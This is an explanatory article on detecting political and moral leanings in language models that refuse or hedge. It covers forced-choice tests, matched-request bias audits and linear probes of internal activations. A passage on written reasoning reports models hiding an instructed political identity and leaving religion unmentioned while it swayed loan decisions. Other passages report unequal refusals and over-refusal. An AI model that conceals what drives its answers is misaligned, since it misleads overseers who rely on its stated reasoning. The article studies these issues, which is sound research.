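# Reading political and moral leanings from language models that hedge or refuse

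## What models do instead of answering, and what could lie behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs to answer questions as assistants, but many assistants give no verdict on contested political and moral questions. They decline, set out both sides or write that they have no view. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, have tried to get past these replies by looking for a political leaning or moral verdict in those numbers. A person who won't tell a pollster how they intend to vote usually has a vote in mind, but we can't assume that a model that gives no verdict has a leaning or verdict to find, so much of the work is finding out whether it does.

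### Four kinds of non-answer

We call a reply a *non-answer* if it gives no verdict on a contested question. When asked whether abortion should be legal, for example, an assistant can refuse, apologizing and offering to talk about something else. It can hedge, saying only that the matter is complex and that opinions differ with culture and conviction. It can give a balanced list of arguments for and against legal abortion. Or it can say that it has no opinion.

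A single reply often mixes these kinds. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the unfinished sentence "Abortion access in America should be..." to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small assistant model whose weights Meta has released. The reply opened with a hedge ("a complex and sensitive topic"), then gave labelled arguments for and against.

The kind of non-answer affects how to interpret what is found inside the model. A refusal contains almost no political language, so a political signal found during one must come from the question or from computation that doesn't appear in the output. A balanced list contains a lot of political language from both camps, and the model's activations respond to each camp's phrases as it writes them. "I have no opinion" is a claim about the model itself, and it may be false.

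### Why developers train for neutrality

OpenAI publishes its reasons in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, it asks the assistant to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI argues that forming opinions is part of a person's autonomy, and that "the goal of an AI assistant is to assist humanity, not to shape it". It concedes that the policy may be controversial, because the assistant will stay neutral on some matters that many people find morally wrong.

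The policy discourages some kinds of non-answer. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda of its own, because refusal endorses the status quo by default. Hedging is also a fault where no serious disagreement exists. The assistant should say clearly that slavery is wrong, and should answer "yes" when asked whether tall people may play sports. An assistant that follows this guidance therefore has to sort questions into contested and settled ones before it replies. The sorting must leave some trace in the model's internal numbers, which a careless researcher could mistake for a political leaning.

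The same document includes two sample replies that OpenAI approves for the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the assistant denies having any opinion and offers to present several perspectives. In the other, it begins with "I believe" but goes on to call the topic complex and summarise both camps. If OpenAI accepts either wording, a model's statement that it has no opinion is weak evidence about the model's leanings. OpenAI also lets a developer instruct the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, in which case the approved reply is an unhedged "No" followed by an argument. For a user who insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce "YES", which by design reflects no opinion.

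OpenAI replaced this text on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

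People outside the companies worry about AI's political influence. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects AI systems to become the main way people get political information, and fears that they will change beliefs as a side effect of some other objective or become tools of deliberate manipulation. Stray finds "objectivity" too incoherent to serve as a standard and proposes *maximum equal approval* instead. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Researchers could run this test, but it measures only how readers judge the answer, so a model could pass with a strong internal tilt or with none.

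### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of *layers* revises that vector one after another. In Llama 3.1 8B the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer makes two additions. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then works on each position separately. If x is the vector on entry, and one ignores some rescaling, the layer computes

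y = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x′ = y + feedforward(y)

and passes x′ to the next layer. Because layers add to the running vector and do not replace it, researchers call it the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and begins again. Whatever decides the next word has to pass through these vectors, which is why people search them for a verdict that the words do not give.

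*Pretraining* on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues a text in whatever voice the text suggests. *Post-training* then makes it an assistant through imitation of example dialogues, optimisation towards preferred replies and, for many models, reinforcement learning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Tam also tested, completed the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege". This does not show that the model had a true opinion which post-training later covered up, because the same base model wrote that Medicare for All, a public health insurance proposal favoured by the American left, would "be a disaster for the American people".

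A *readout* is any procedure that turns activations into a score or a description. The commonest is the *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from an activation x. A linear probe has a vector of weights w and a constant b, and computes

s = w · x + b

A logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives about 88%. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, trained a probe of this type for each political party in several countries. Their examples came from voting-advice tools such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, where parties give and explain their positions on short statements. For x, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of a text, at layers from 50% to 90% of the model's depth.

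A probe learns whatever difference in the activations best separates its labelled examples. If one party's texts are longer and more formal than the other's, w can reflect length and formality as well as policy, and the accuracy figure will not show this.

*Steering* is the usual way to check whether a direction affects the model's output. The researcher replaces x with x + αd while the model is writing, where d is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push, and looks for a change in the text. Alternatively, the researcher removes the part of x that lies along d. A change in the probe's own score is not evidence of an effect, because adding αd shifts that score by α(w · d) even if the model writes exactly the same words.

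### Recognising a position and holding it

Recognizing that the sentence "Abortion ends a human life, and the law should forbid it" is anti-abortion helps a model predict what comes next. If a columnist who supports abortion rights quotes the sentence to rebut it, the sentence is still conservative, but the columnist disagrees with it. If a user asks the model to label the sentence as liberal or conservative, "conservative" is the correct answer, and giving it does not commit the model to a political position.

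A probe trained on texts with party labels may well give a high conservative score in all of these cases. The score could reflect the model's knowledge of who believes what, the slant and style of the text in front of it, or its own disposition to take that side. Only the last of these is a *leaning*, a consistent tendency towards one side of contested questions.

Ball and colleagues give a large-scale example, although their aim was to forecast elections. They wrote prompts describing imaginary voters by age, education, employment, political orientation and views on issues such as immigration. They had already used their probes to find components of the network that promote words linked to each party, and they measured how strongly each description activated those components. They did this for seven models and six national elections, in more than 24 million configurations. Summed over many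 imaginary voters, the internal activity often matched real election surveys better than the models' output probabilities did.

So a model can hold detailed political information that its output expresses badly. But that information is about voters. The party-linked activity changed with the person described in the prompt while the model's weights stayed the same, so measuring it for a single description would show the party associated with that description, not the model's own.

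### Four hypotheses about a non-answer

Suppose a model produces a balanced list of arguments about abortion, and a readout of its activations returns a score. At least four accounts of the model could explain this, and they lead to different predictions.

**(a) The model has a verdict and withholds it.** There is a precedent in factual questions. Ball and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which probes on internal states ranked answers by correctness better than methods that relied on the output, with an average improvement of 40% across three models. A model can apparently encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. Researchers can check a factual readout against the truth, but abortion has no answer key, so the evidence has to come from consistency. If the model has a verdict, a readout taken just before the reply should favour the same side however the question is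 worded, and the model should take that side when an instruction permits it to choose freely. (The instruction must not suggest a side, or the experiment only shows that the model follows instructions.) It would count against a withheld verdict if the score followed the wording instead of the position, reversing when "should abortion be legal?" becomes "should abortion be banned?", or if steering could produce either verdict equally easily.

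**(b) The model represents both positions and favours neither.** If so, researchers should be able to read the case for and the case against from the activations, at about equal strength. They need a separate readout for each side, because a single left–right probe cannot distinguish a model with two well-developed opposing positions from a model with none. If the probe's score is the strength of one side minus the strength of the other, 3 − 3 and 0 − 0 both come to zero. A probe's neutral point also depends on the texts it was trained on, so a small offset on every question may have no political meaning. A tilt that remains after calibration on neutral material and favours the same side across many contested questions would be evidence against this account.

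**(c) The model represents only the topic, or the slant of the text it reads.** This is the simplest explanation of a high probe score, and a researcher should rule it out first. If it is correct, the score depends on the words, regardless of who is speaking. A sentence about abortion would score the same whether an author endorses it or quotes it to reject it, and the score would rise and fall through a balanced list as the model writes each side's paragraph. Style can also affect the score, and Tam traced part of a right-leaning score in Llama to formal, list-like prose. Evidence against this explanation would be a readout that separates endorsement from quotation when the words are identical, or one that predicts which side the model will later take better than the text of the prompt does.

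**(d) The model has no settled position until a format makes it produce one.** A *forced choice*, a question that allows only set options such as "agree" and "disagree", rules out a balanced reply, and Tam suggests that the left-leaning results of many such tests may be a product of the format. OpenAI's imaginary coin is the extreme case. If this account is right, a readout on the open question should find no stable position. A preference should appear only after the model has seen the options, and it should change with their order, their labels or the wording around them. It would count against this account if a readout taken before the model had seen any options predicted its later choice across many formats.

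More than one of these accounts can be true of the same model. A model may have a firm verdict on euthanasia but no settled view on tax rates. Hypothesis (c) can also be true of everything a particular probe detects while a withheld verdict is encoded elsewhere in the activations, in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Showing that a probe measures slant therefore means its results are not evidence of a leaning, but it does not prove that the model has none.

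## Recording the stated answer before looking inside

A probe returns a score for any text, so a score alone can't show that a model is withholding something. Suppose a probe gives a right-leaning score on a question about rent control. If the model openly argues for rent control in half its replies, it is withholding little, and the probe is either wrong or detecting something else. If the model never takes a side in free text but always picks "disagree" when forced to agree or disagree with a statement supporting rent control, that choice is consistent with the score. Researchers therefore need to record the *stated answer*, which is whatever the model writes, either freely or under a forced choice.

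### How often the model gives no verdict

Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a refusal on one run and an argument on the next. The researcher therefore asks the plain question many times, sorts the replies into refusals, hedges, balanced lists and claims to have no opinion, and records how often each kind occurs.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models the official booklets for 48 Swiss federal referenda and told them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given only the short German summary, and Barmettler had to leave it out of the voting results. He counted every ambiguous or multi-paragraph reply as a refusal, so the 98% may include hedges and balanced lists.

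Researchers also have to decide how to score questions the model didn't answer. A common shortcut is to assign them the neutral midpoint of the scale. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and averages −1 on the other 40, on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). Scoring the refusals as zero gives an average of −0.4, which makes a model that mostly refuses look like a moderate. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) found that their own software had been doing this, without reporting it, whenever it couldn't read a reply. They had few such replies, so the correction moved their main averages by no more than 0.124 percentage points, but the effect would be larger in a test with more refusals.

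### Making the model choose

The best-known forced-choice instrument is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz for people. It has 62 statements, one of which is that nobody chooses their country of birth, so it is foolish to be proud of it. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), the respondent must strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). A trolley dilemma can also be posed as a forced choice, with one letter for pulling the lever and another for leaving it alone.

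Bućan and colleagues used a similar 70-item quiz that does have a neutral option, which lets researchers count non-answers even in a forced choice. In May 2026 they ran seven commercial models through it ten times in each of 13 conditions, collecting 63,700 answers. With no political instructions, the models chose "neutral" 37.93% of the time on average, ranging from 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Because "neutral" scores zero, a model that picks it four times in five lands near the centre almost regardless of its other answers. A compass position therefore means little without the neutral rate.

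In the other 12 conditions, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) described a political persona in the second person, with phrases such as "You believe...". The neutral rate fell to 1.92% under the radical economic-left persona and below 1% under the most extreme authoritarian and libertarian personas.

The models moved in whichever direction the persona pointed. The hardline authoritarian persona moved all seven models past the midpoint to the authoritarian side of the quiz's government axis, and the radical libertarian persona moved them the other way. They were following instructions, so their answers under a persona aren't evidence of opinions that the neutral answers had concealed. The drop in neutral answers does show that the models can apply a political view to a statement, so their neutral answers don't come from an inability to do so.

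Bućan and colleagues attribute about 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis to the persona, and less than 3% on either to the choice of model. They acknowledge that the persona's share is large partly because they wrote the personas to span the political range.

### The probabilities behind the chosen option

With access to a model's output probabilities, a researcher can see how close the choice was. The usual method takes the probability of each option's token at the first position of the reply and rescales so that the options sum to one:

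q(agree) = p(agree) / (p(agree) + p(disagree))

Rescaling can make a refusal look like an opinion. Suppose the model gives 3% to "agree", 1% to "disagree" and 90% to "I", the first word of "I don't have personal views". Then q(agree) is 75%, even though the model was about to decline. The record should therefore include the sum p(agree) + p(disagree), here 4%, alongside q.

Even when most of the probability is on the answer options, the first token can point to a different answer from the full reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and found that they did not match in models trained to follow instructions. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were more accurate and less affected by the order of the options. The first token did worse in models where it disagreed with the text more often. A large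 share of the replies from one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, were refusals, and first-token scores were especially unreliable on sensitive topics. These models are old, but the comparison is easy to repeat on a new one.

Asking the question with the options in both orders lets us correct for position bias. Let L be the log-odds of "agree", log(p(agree)/p(disagree)), and suppose it is the sum of a preference t and a bias of size b towards whichever option comes first. Listing "agree" first gives L₁ = t + b, and listing it second gives L₂ = t − b, so t = (L₁ + L₂)/2. If L₁ is 2 and L₂ is −1, the preference is 0.5 and the position bias is 1.5.

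The same trick works for *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with any statement. The researcher asks the model how much it agrees with a statement and with its negation, then takes half the difference between the two scores. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) names acquiescence as a risk of its five-point agreement scale, so it also collects open-text answers.

### Does forcing a choice reveal a leaning or create one?

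Forced-choice tests rule out balanced replies because such a reply would look the same whether or not the model had a leaning. The results are too regular to be noise. Barmettler gave the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire Smartvote to 66 models from 27 families and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the national parliament. All the models fell within one narrow region left of the parliament's average, with no detectable difference by country of origin or between open and closed weights. Earlier studies using other questionnaires had also placed most assistants left of centre.

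The best-known objection to these tests is that the wording of the prompt and the format of the answer can change the position a model appears to hold. Röttger and others showed this in a 2024 paper whose title includes the phrase "political compass or spinning arrow". *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that prompt phrasing shifts the scores, and found that ordinary generation settings hardly matter. It also found that further training on politically neutral text moved the scores about as much as training on political text did. Neutral text such as mathematical formulae doesn't change people's politics, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that the test measures the same thing in models as in people.

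A 2026 audit by Sakhawat and others, cited by Barmettler, has since given a partial answer. The identity of the model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%, so comparisons between models seem to survive rewording. That audit kept the persona fixed and varied the wording, whereas Bućan and colleagues varied the persona and kept the wording fixed, which is why the model explains nearly all the variation in one study and almost none in the other. Neither result settles the dispute, because a stable ranking can still be an artefact if models differ reliably in how they react to being pressed for an answer.

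A better test is whether forced answers predict anything else the model does. Barmettler used referenda to test this. For each model, he correlated the parties' left–right positions with how often the model agreed with them, so a negative number means more agreement with the left. The average correlation was −0.77 on the Smartvote questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, where most models agreed most with the centre and centre-right. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the centre-right FDP by 6, although part of the fall comes from replacing a four-point scale with yes or no. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes, but with only eight models the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

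Two of the eight models showed almost no political leaning. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so a researcher who tested Grok only on conservative proposals would have called it left-wing.

These findings weaken the claim that a questionnaire measures a general leaning, but they don't prove that forcing an answer creates one. The referenda also forced a choice, since the models had to answer with a single word. The material differed, with short policy questions in the questionnaire and summaries of actual laws in the referenda.

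Röttger and others have moved to open-ended requests with IssueBench, which inserts political issues into templates drawn from real chat logs and judges the stance of the full reply. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, argues that templates bring back some of the old problem. He had people rank prompts by how likely a real user would be to type them. Templated prompts came first 24.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% for real prompts and 36.1% for prompts written by a language model. When language models did the ranking, the gap between templates and the best-ranked group was twice as wide, so a model under test may be able to tell that a templated request is artificial, though Chalkidis did not test whether this changes its answer. In his case study of two models, templated prompts meant to be neutral overstated the leaning in the direction of the phrase inserted into the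 template.

This evidence supports recording a forced answer as one behaviour among several. A readout that matches it has predicted what the model does when forced to answer, but the researcher still has to show that the preference exists outside that format.

### Role-play as a way past neutrality

Researchers can also get a model to take a position without giving it a list of options. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as a union drive or a city's surveillance cameras. Each scenario has four stages with growing pressure to take a stand, and at each stage the model writes its character's private thoughts and then a response. Three models act as judges, and two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1, are also being tested. The judges score ten traits, five coded liberal and five conservative, and these scores are combined into one score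 from −100 (right) to 100 (left). They also rate commitment from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance with action).

Commitment rose from 3.08 under direct questioning to an average of 4.47 in the role-play. Seven of the eight models leaned left, with averages between about 25 and 39. The exception was Grok, at −7.81, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper also gives −22.7 and −17.84 for Grok elsewhere, so its exact score is unreliable.

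The scale's zero point may also be off. Khetan and Khetan had their judges score a response written to be balanced, and the judges gave it +15.5. Measured from that score, Claude's average of 24.79 is about 9 points to the left, and most of its apparent lean disappears. One control response is weak evidence for recalibrating a scale, but it is enough to make the raw scores doubtful.

A deeper problem is that the scenario gives the model a character to play. Khetan and Khetan say they can't fully separate the model's tendencies from the character's. The "private thoughts" don't help, because the model also writes them in character.

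### Treating matched requests unequally

A model can decline to take sides and still serve one side better. To detect this, researchers send two requests that differ only in their political direction and compare the replies. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this unequal treatment *covert political bias*. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms. When given the same request about Islam, it refused to attack the religion as a whole, then offered to criticise particular laws and movements.

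They built 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked for both praise and criticism of each. A judge model then gave two kinds of marks:

- *Sentiment consistency* measures whether the rhetoric is even. The judge reads both replies together, looks for 38 techniques such as selective caveats, and marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
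- *Helpfulness consistency* measures whether the model does what the user asked. The judge marks each reply separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

A model can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Hedging everything keeps its tone even but helps nobody, while enthusiastically doing whatever the user asks is helpful but makes each answer one-sided. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on sentiment and 76.3% on helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and 72.8%. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%.

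Neither score shows which side a model favours, which is the most important fact for someone looking for a leaning. A model that always favours the left can get the same sentiment score as one that always favours the right. The helpfulness score also hides unequal treatment, because it averages over single replies. If the three marks are evenly spaced, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both. The researcher should keep the replies in their pairs and record a signed difference, left minus right.

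### The developers' own tests

AI companies run similar tests on their products. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Its main measure, even-handedness, is whether both replies in a pair show similar depth, engagement and evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
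| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Refusals were uncommon, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Anthropic warned that some models ran with their makers' system prompts and others without, and that such prompts affect the results.

The results also depend on which model does the grading. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same material, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, and the two differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

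OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rejects multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass because they cover little of what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI instead wrote about 500 questions, asking about each of 100 topics in five tones from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A grader model checks each reply for five faults, including giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale where 0 is perfectly objective, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Refusals were rare. Charged liberal questions biased the replies more than charged conservative ones did, which could reflect a political leaning or just a stronger tendency to echo liberal users.

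Anthropic gives political even-handedness its own section in a 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Also in 2026, Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public test on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount, so the replies became more even partly because they became less useful.

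The companies designed these tests to check that their models behave as intended. As with Stray's approval test, a model could do well on them whether it has a strong internal tilt or none.

### When the written reasoning omits the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not always reveal a political influence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, on Political Compass statements. They told it to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or a radical version of either. In one condition, they also told it never to mention this identity and to make its reasoning appear neutral.

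Without the order to conceal, the model cited its assigned identity in 18% to 89% of the cases where its answer changed, depending on the identity. With the order, it never did, yet the answers still shifted. Agreement with the statements rose by 14.5 percentage points for the Democrat, 23.4 for the Republican and 38.7 for the radical Republican. (The radical Democrat's rise of 12.9 points narrowly missed significance.)

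Arcuschin and colleagues take the larger Republican shifts as indirect support for the view that the model starts out closer to the Democrats. That inference is weak because some Compass statements are left-wing and others right-wing, so greater agreement does not by itself show a move in either political direction. Both parties' identities also made the model agree more, and the direct comparison between Republican and Democrat was not significant.

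The experiment's more useful finding is that a model can keep a political influence out of its written reasoning when told to. Models also omit influences without being told to. In the paper's main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Reasoning that never mentions politics is therefore poor evidence that politics played no part. Researchers can also use the concealed identities to test a readout, because they know which identity the model is concealing and can check whether the readout finds it.

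### What to record for each question

| Measure | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, asked repeatedly | Rate of refusals, hedges, balanced lists and "no opinion" replies | A tilt within the balanced replies |
| Forced choice | Answers to the statement and its negation, with and without a neutral option | Whether the preference exists outside the format |
| Option-token probabilities | Log-odds in both orders, and the total probability on the options | A written answer that differs from the first token |
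| Realistic request or role-play | Stance and strength of commitment | Whether the stance comes from the model, the character or the prompt's wording |
| Matched left and right requests | Signed difference in help and in tone | A leaning that does not affect how well the model serves each side |
| Written reasoning | Whether it cites the factor that changed the answer | Any influence the model leaves out |

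## Training a probe for political leaning

After recording the model's stated answers, the researcher needs a readout to compare them with. Most political readouts are linear probes. To make one, the researcher collects material with political labels, runs it through the model, saves the activations at one layer and token position, and fits a linear formula that predicts the labels from them. The formula must also predict the labels well for authors and topics left out of the fitting before the researcher applies it to new activations, such as those saved when the model hedges or refuses.

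### Labels, layers and token positions

A label can describe a person, a party or a single statement. The choice of label largely settles what the probe detects.

How well a probe works also depends on the layer it reads. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), which fitted probes to left-leaning and right-leaning prompts, found the strongest ideological signal in the middle layers. Early layers mostly captured vocabulary, and very late ones mainly affected fluency. Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and keep the best. They should pick it using data that isn't in the final test, because the highest score among 32 probes is partly luck.

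Many researchers read the model's state at the last token of a text, since attention has by then brought in information from everything before it. Others average over all the tokens, as Ball and colleagues did. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) found that in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this choice hardly affected how well the directions steered political text. The choice matters more for a non-answer, because the last token before the reply gives the model's state before it has written anything, whereas an average over the reply also reflects the arguments the model has written.

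If a random split puts half of a senator's tweets in the training set and half in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the senator's favourite hashtags. Putting all of each author's tweets in the same set prevents this. Testing on topics left out of training reveals whether the probe has learnt, for example, which party talks about the border but nothing that helps it classify tweets about taxes.

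### Fitting the direction

Let h be the activation for one text and w the list of weights to be found. The simplest method takes the average activation of the right-wing texts, μ_R, and subtracts the average of the left-wing texts, μ_L:

w = μ_R − μ_L

Logistic regression also works with two-way labels. It uses the logistic function given earlier to turn w · h + b into the probability that a text is right-wing. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually plus a penalty λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised.

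Ridge regression suits labels that are numbers, such as a position y between −1 and 1. It minimises

Σ (y − w · h)² + λ‖w‖²

over all the training texts. The exact solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where H has one activation per row, y now lists all the labels and I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred texts could fit accidents of the sample.

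Each method produces a direction w. To score a new activation, the researcher projects it on that direction, multiplying entry by entry and adding up:

s = h · w

Suppose activations had only two entries, and we had two left-wing texts (labelled −1) and two right-wing texts (labelled 1).

| Text | Activation h | Score, difference of means | Score, ridge with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left A | (−3, −2) | −6 | −0.75 |
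| Left B | (1, 2) | 2 | −0.59 |
| Right A | (−1, −2) | −2 | 0.59 |
| Right B | (3, 2) | 6 | 0.75 |

The left-wing average is (−1, 0) and the right-wing average is (1, 0), so the difference of means is w = (2, 0), which puts Left B and Right A on the wrong side. Ridge regression gives w = (0.67, −0.63) and classifies all four correctly. The second entry has the same average in both groups, but something else, perhaps the length of the text, moves both entries together. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes that effect.

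As λ grows, the ridge direction turns back towards (2, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a family of such directions, with the best separator at one end and the difference of means at the other. In a real model, the two ends can differ greatly in how well they separate the groups. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used tweets by members of Congress and measured the chance that a random Republican tweet outscores a random Democratic one. That chance was 94.5% for logistic regression and 71.5% for the difference of means at the same layer.

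A direction that separates the classes better can be less stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions on separate halves of a set of topics and compared them. In English, across four models, agreement between the halves ranged from 0.46 to 0.79 for differences of means and from 0.14 to 0.37 for logistic regression, although the layers had been chosen to suit differences of means. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted three kinds of direction to one non-political distinction in Llama 3.1 8B. All three separated the classes cleanly, but the average cosine similarity between pairs was 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

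It is therefore risky to assume that a model has a single political direction. Two probes can classify partisan texts the same way but score a neutral reply differently, so a claimed leaning should appear under more than one fitting method.

### Learning from lawmakers

In the most thorough early test, *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) used members of the US Congress and took their labels from DW-NOMINATE, a scale that political scientists compute from recorded votes.

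*X-Politics* (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, 2009), co-written by two of NOMINATE's inventors, explains the idea by comparison with a road atlas, where a table of driving distances contains enough information to redraw the map. Votes can also supply distances. If two senators both vote on 500 motions and disagree on 200, they are 0.40 apart, and a full table of such distances yields a map of the Senate. NOMINATE works directly from the votes rather than from a table of distances. For each vote, it fits a line across the map, with predicted yes votes on one side and predicted no votes on the other. Its predictions are more confident for members further from the line.

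Describing votes in Congress took two dimensions in the 1960s, when civil rights divided both parties. By 2007 a single dimension accounted for about 93% of voting choices. Kim and colleagues used lawmakers' scores on this dimension, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), as the labels for their probe. A score describes how a lawmaker votes, which depends on party pressure and constituents as well as conviction.

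The researchers wrote one prompt for the president and one for each member of the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 politicians in all. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and began the reply with "In 2019 [name] said that". They gave these prompts to the 7-billion-parameter versions of three chat models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna.

Kim and colleagues probed *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up each attention step, rather than the residual stream. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they fitted 1,024 ridge regressions, one per head. They trained each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They scored each probe by rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe puts everyone in the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one.

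The best single heads reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Most of the good heads were in the middle layers. Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.864 and 0.885. Small neural networks did no better overall than the linear probes, which suggests that a linear function captures most of what these heads encode about the scale. When the scores were shuffled among the politicians, the best heads reached only about 0.15.

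A correlation of 0.85 sounds like a fine-grained measure of ideology, but much of it can come from knowing who belongs to which party. According to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today’s Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014), a page since updated, the parties' scores have not overlapped in the House since 2002 or in the Senate since 2004. Suppose the parties are equal in size and a probe separates them perfectly. If r is its rank correlation within each party, its overall rank correlation is

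ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

A probe that separated the two parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would still score 0.75. A score of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The probes therefore probably carry some information beyond party, but less than 0.85 suggests.

An earlier experiment on model output shows the same effect. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) had ChatGPT compare senators in pairs and turned the answers into a scale. The scale's correlation with DW-NOMINATE was 0.967 across the Senate, but 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Language models evidently encode a lot of information about named politicians, and a probe on a politician's name can use it.

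### From names to news outlets and essays

The models might simply have memorised the published scores. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the probes trained on lawmakers, without refitting them, to prompts naming 400 American news outlets. They compared the probes' predictions with scores from Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels rate each outlet's articles. The rank correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

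Memorised voting scores can't explain that, because news outlets don't vote in Congress. The probes must have found something that lawmakers and outlets share. But each prompt still named a source whose politics the model could have learnt from its training text, so the result supports general knowledge of who stands where. (Transfer to parties abroad was weaker, at 0.531 overall.)

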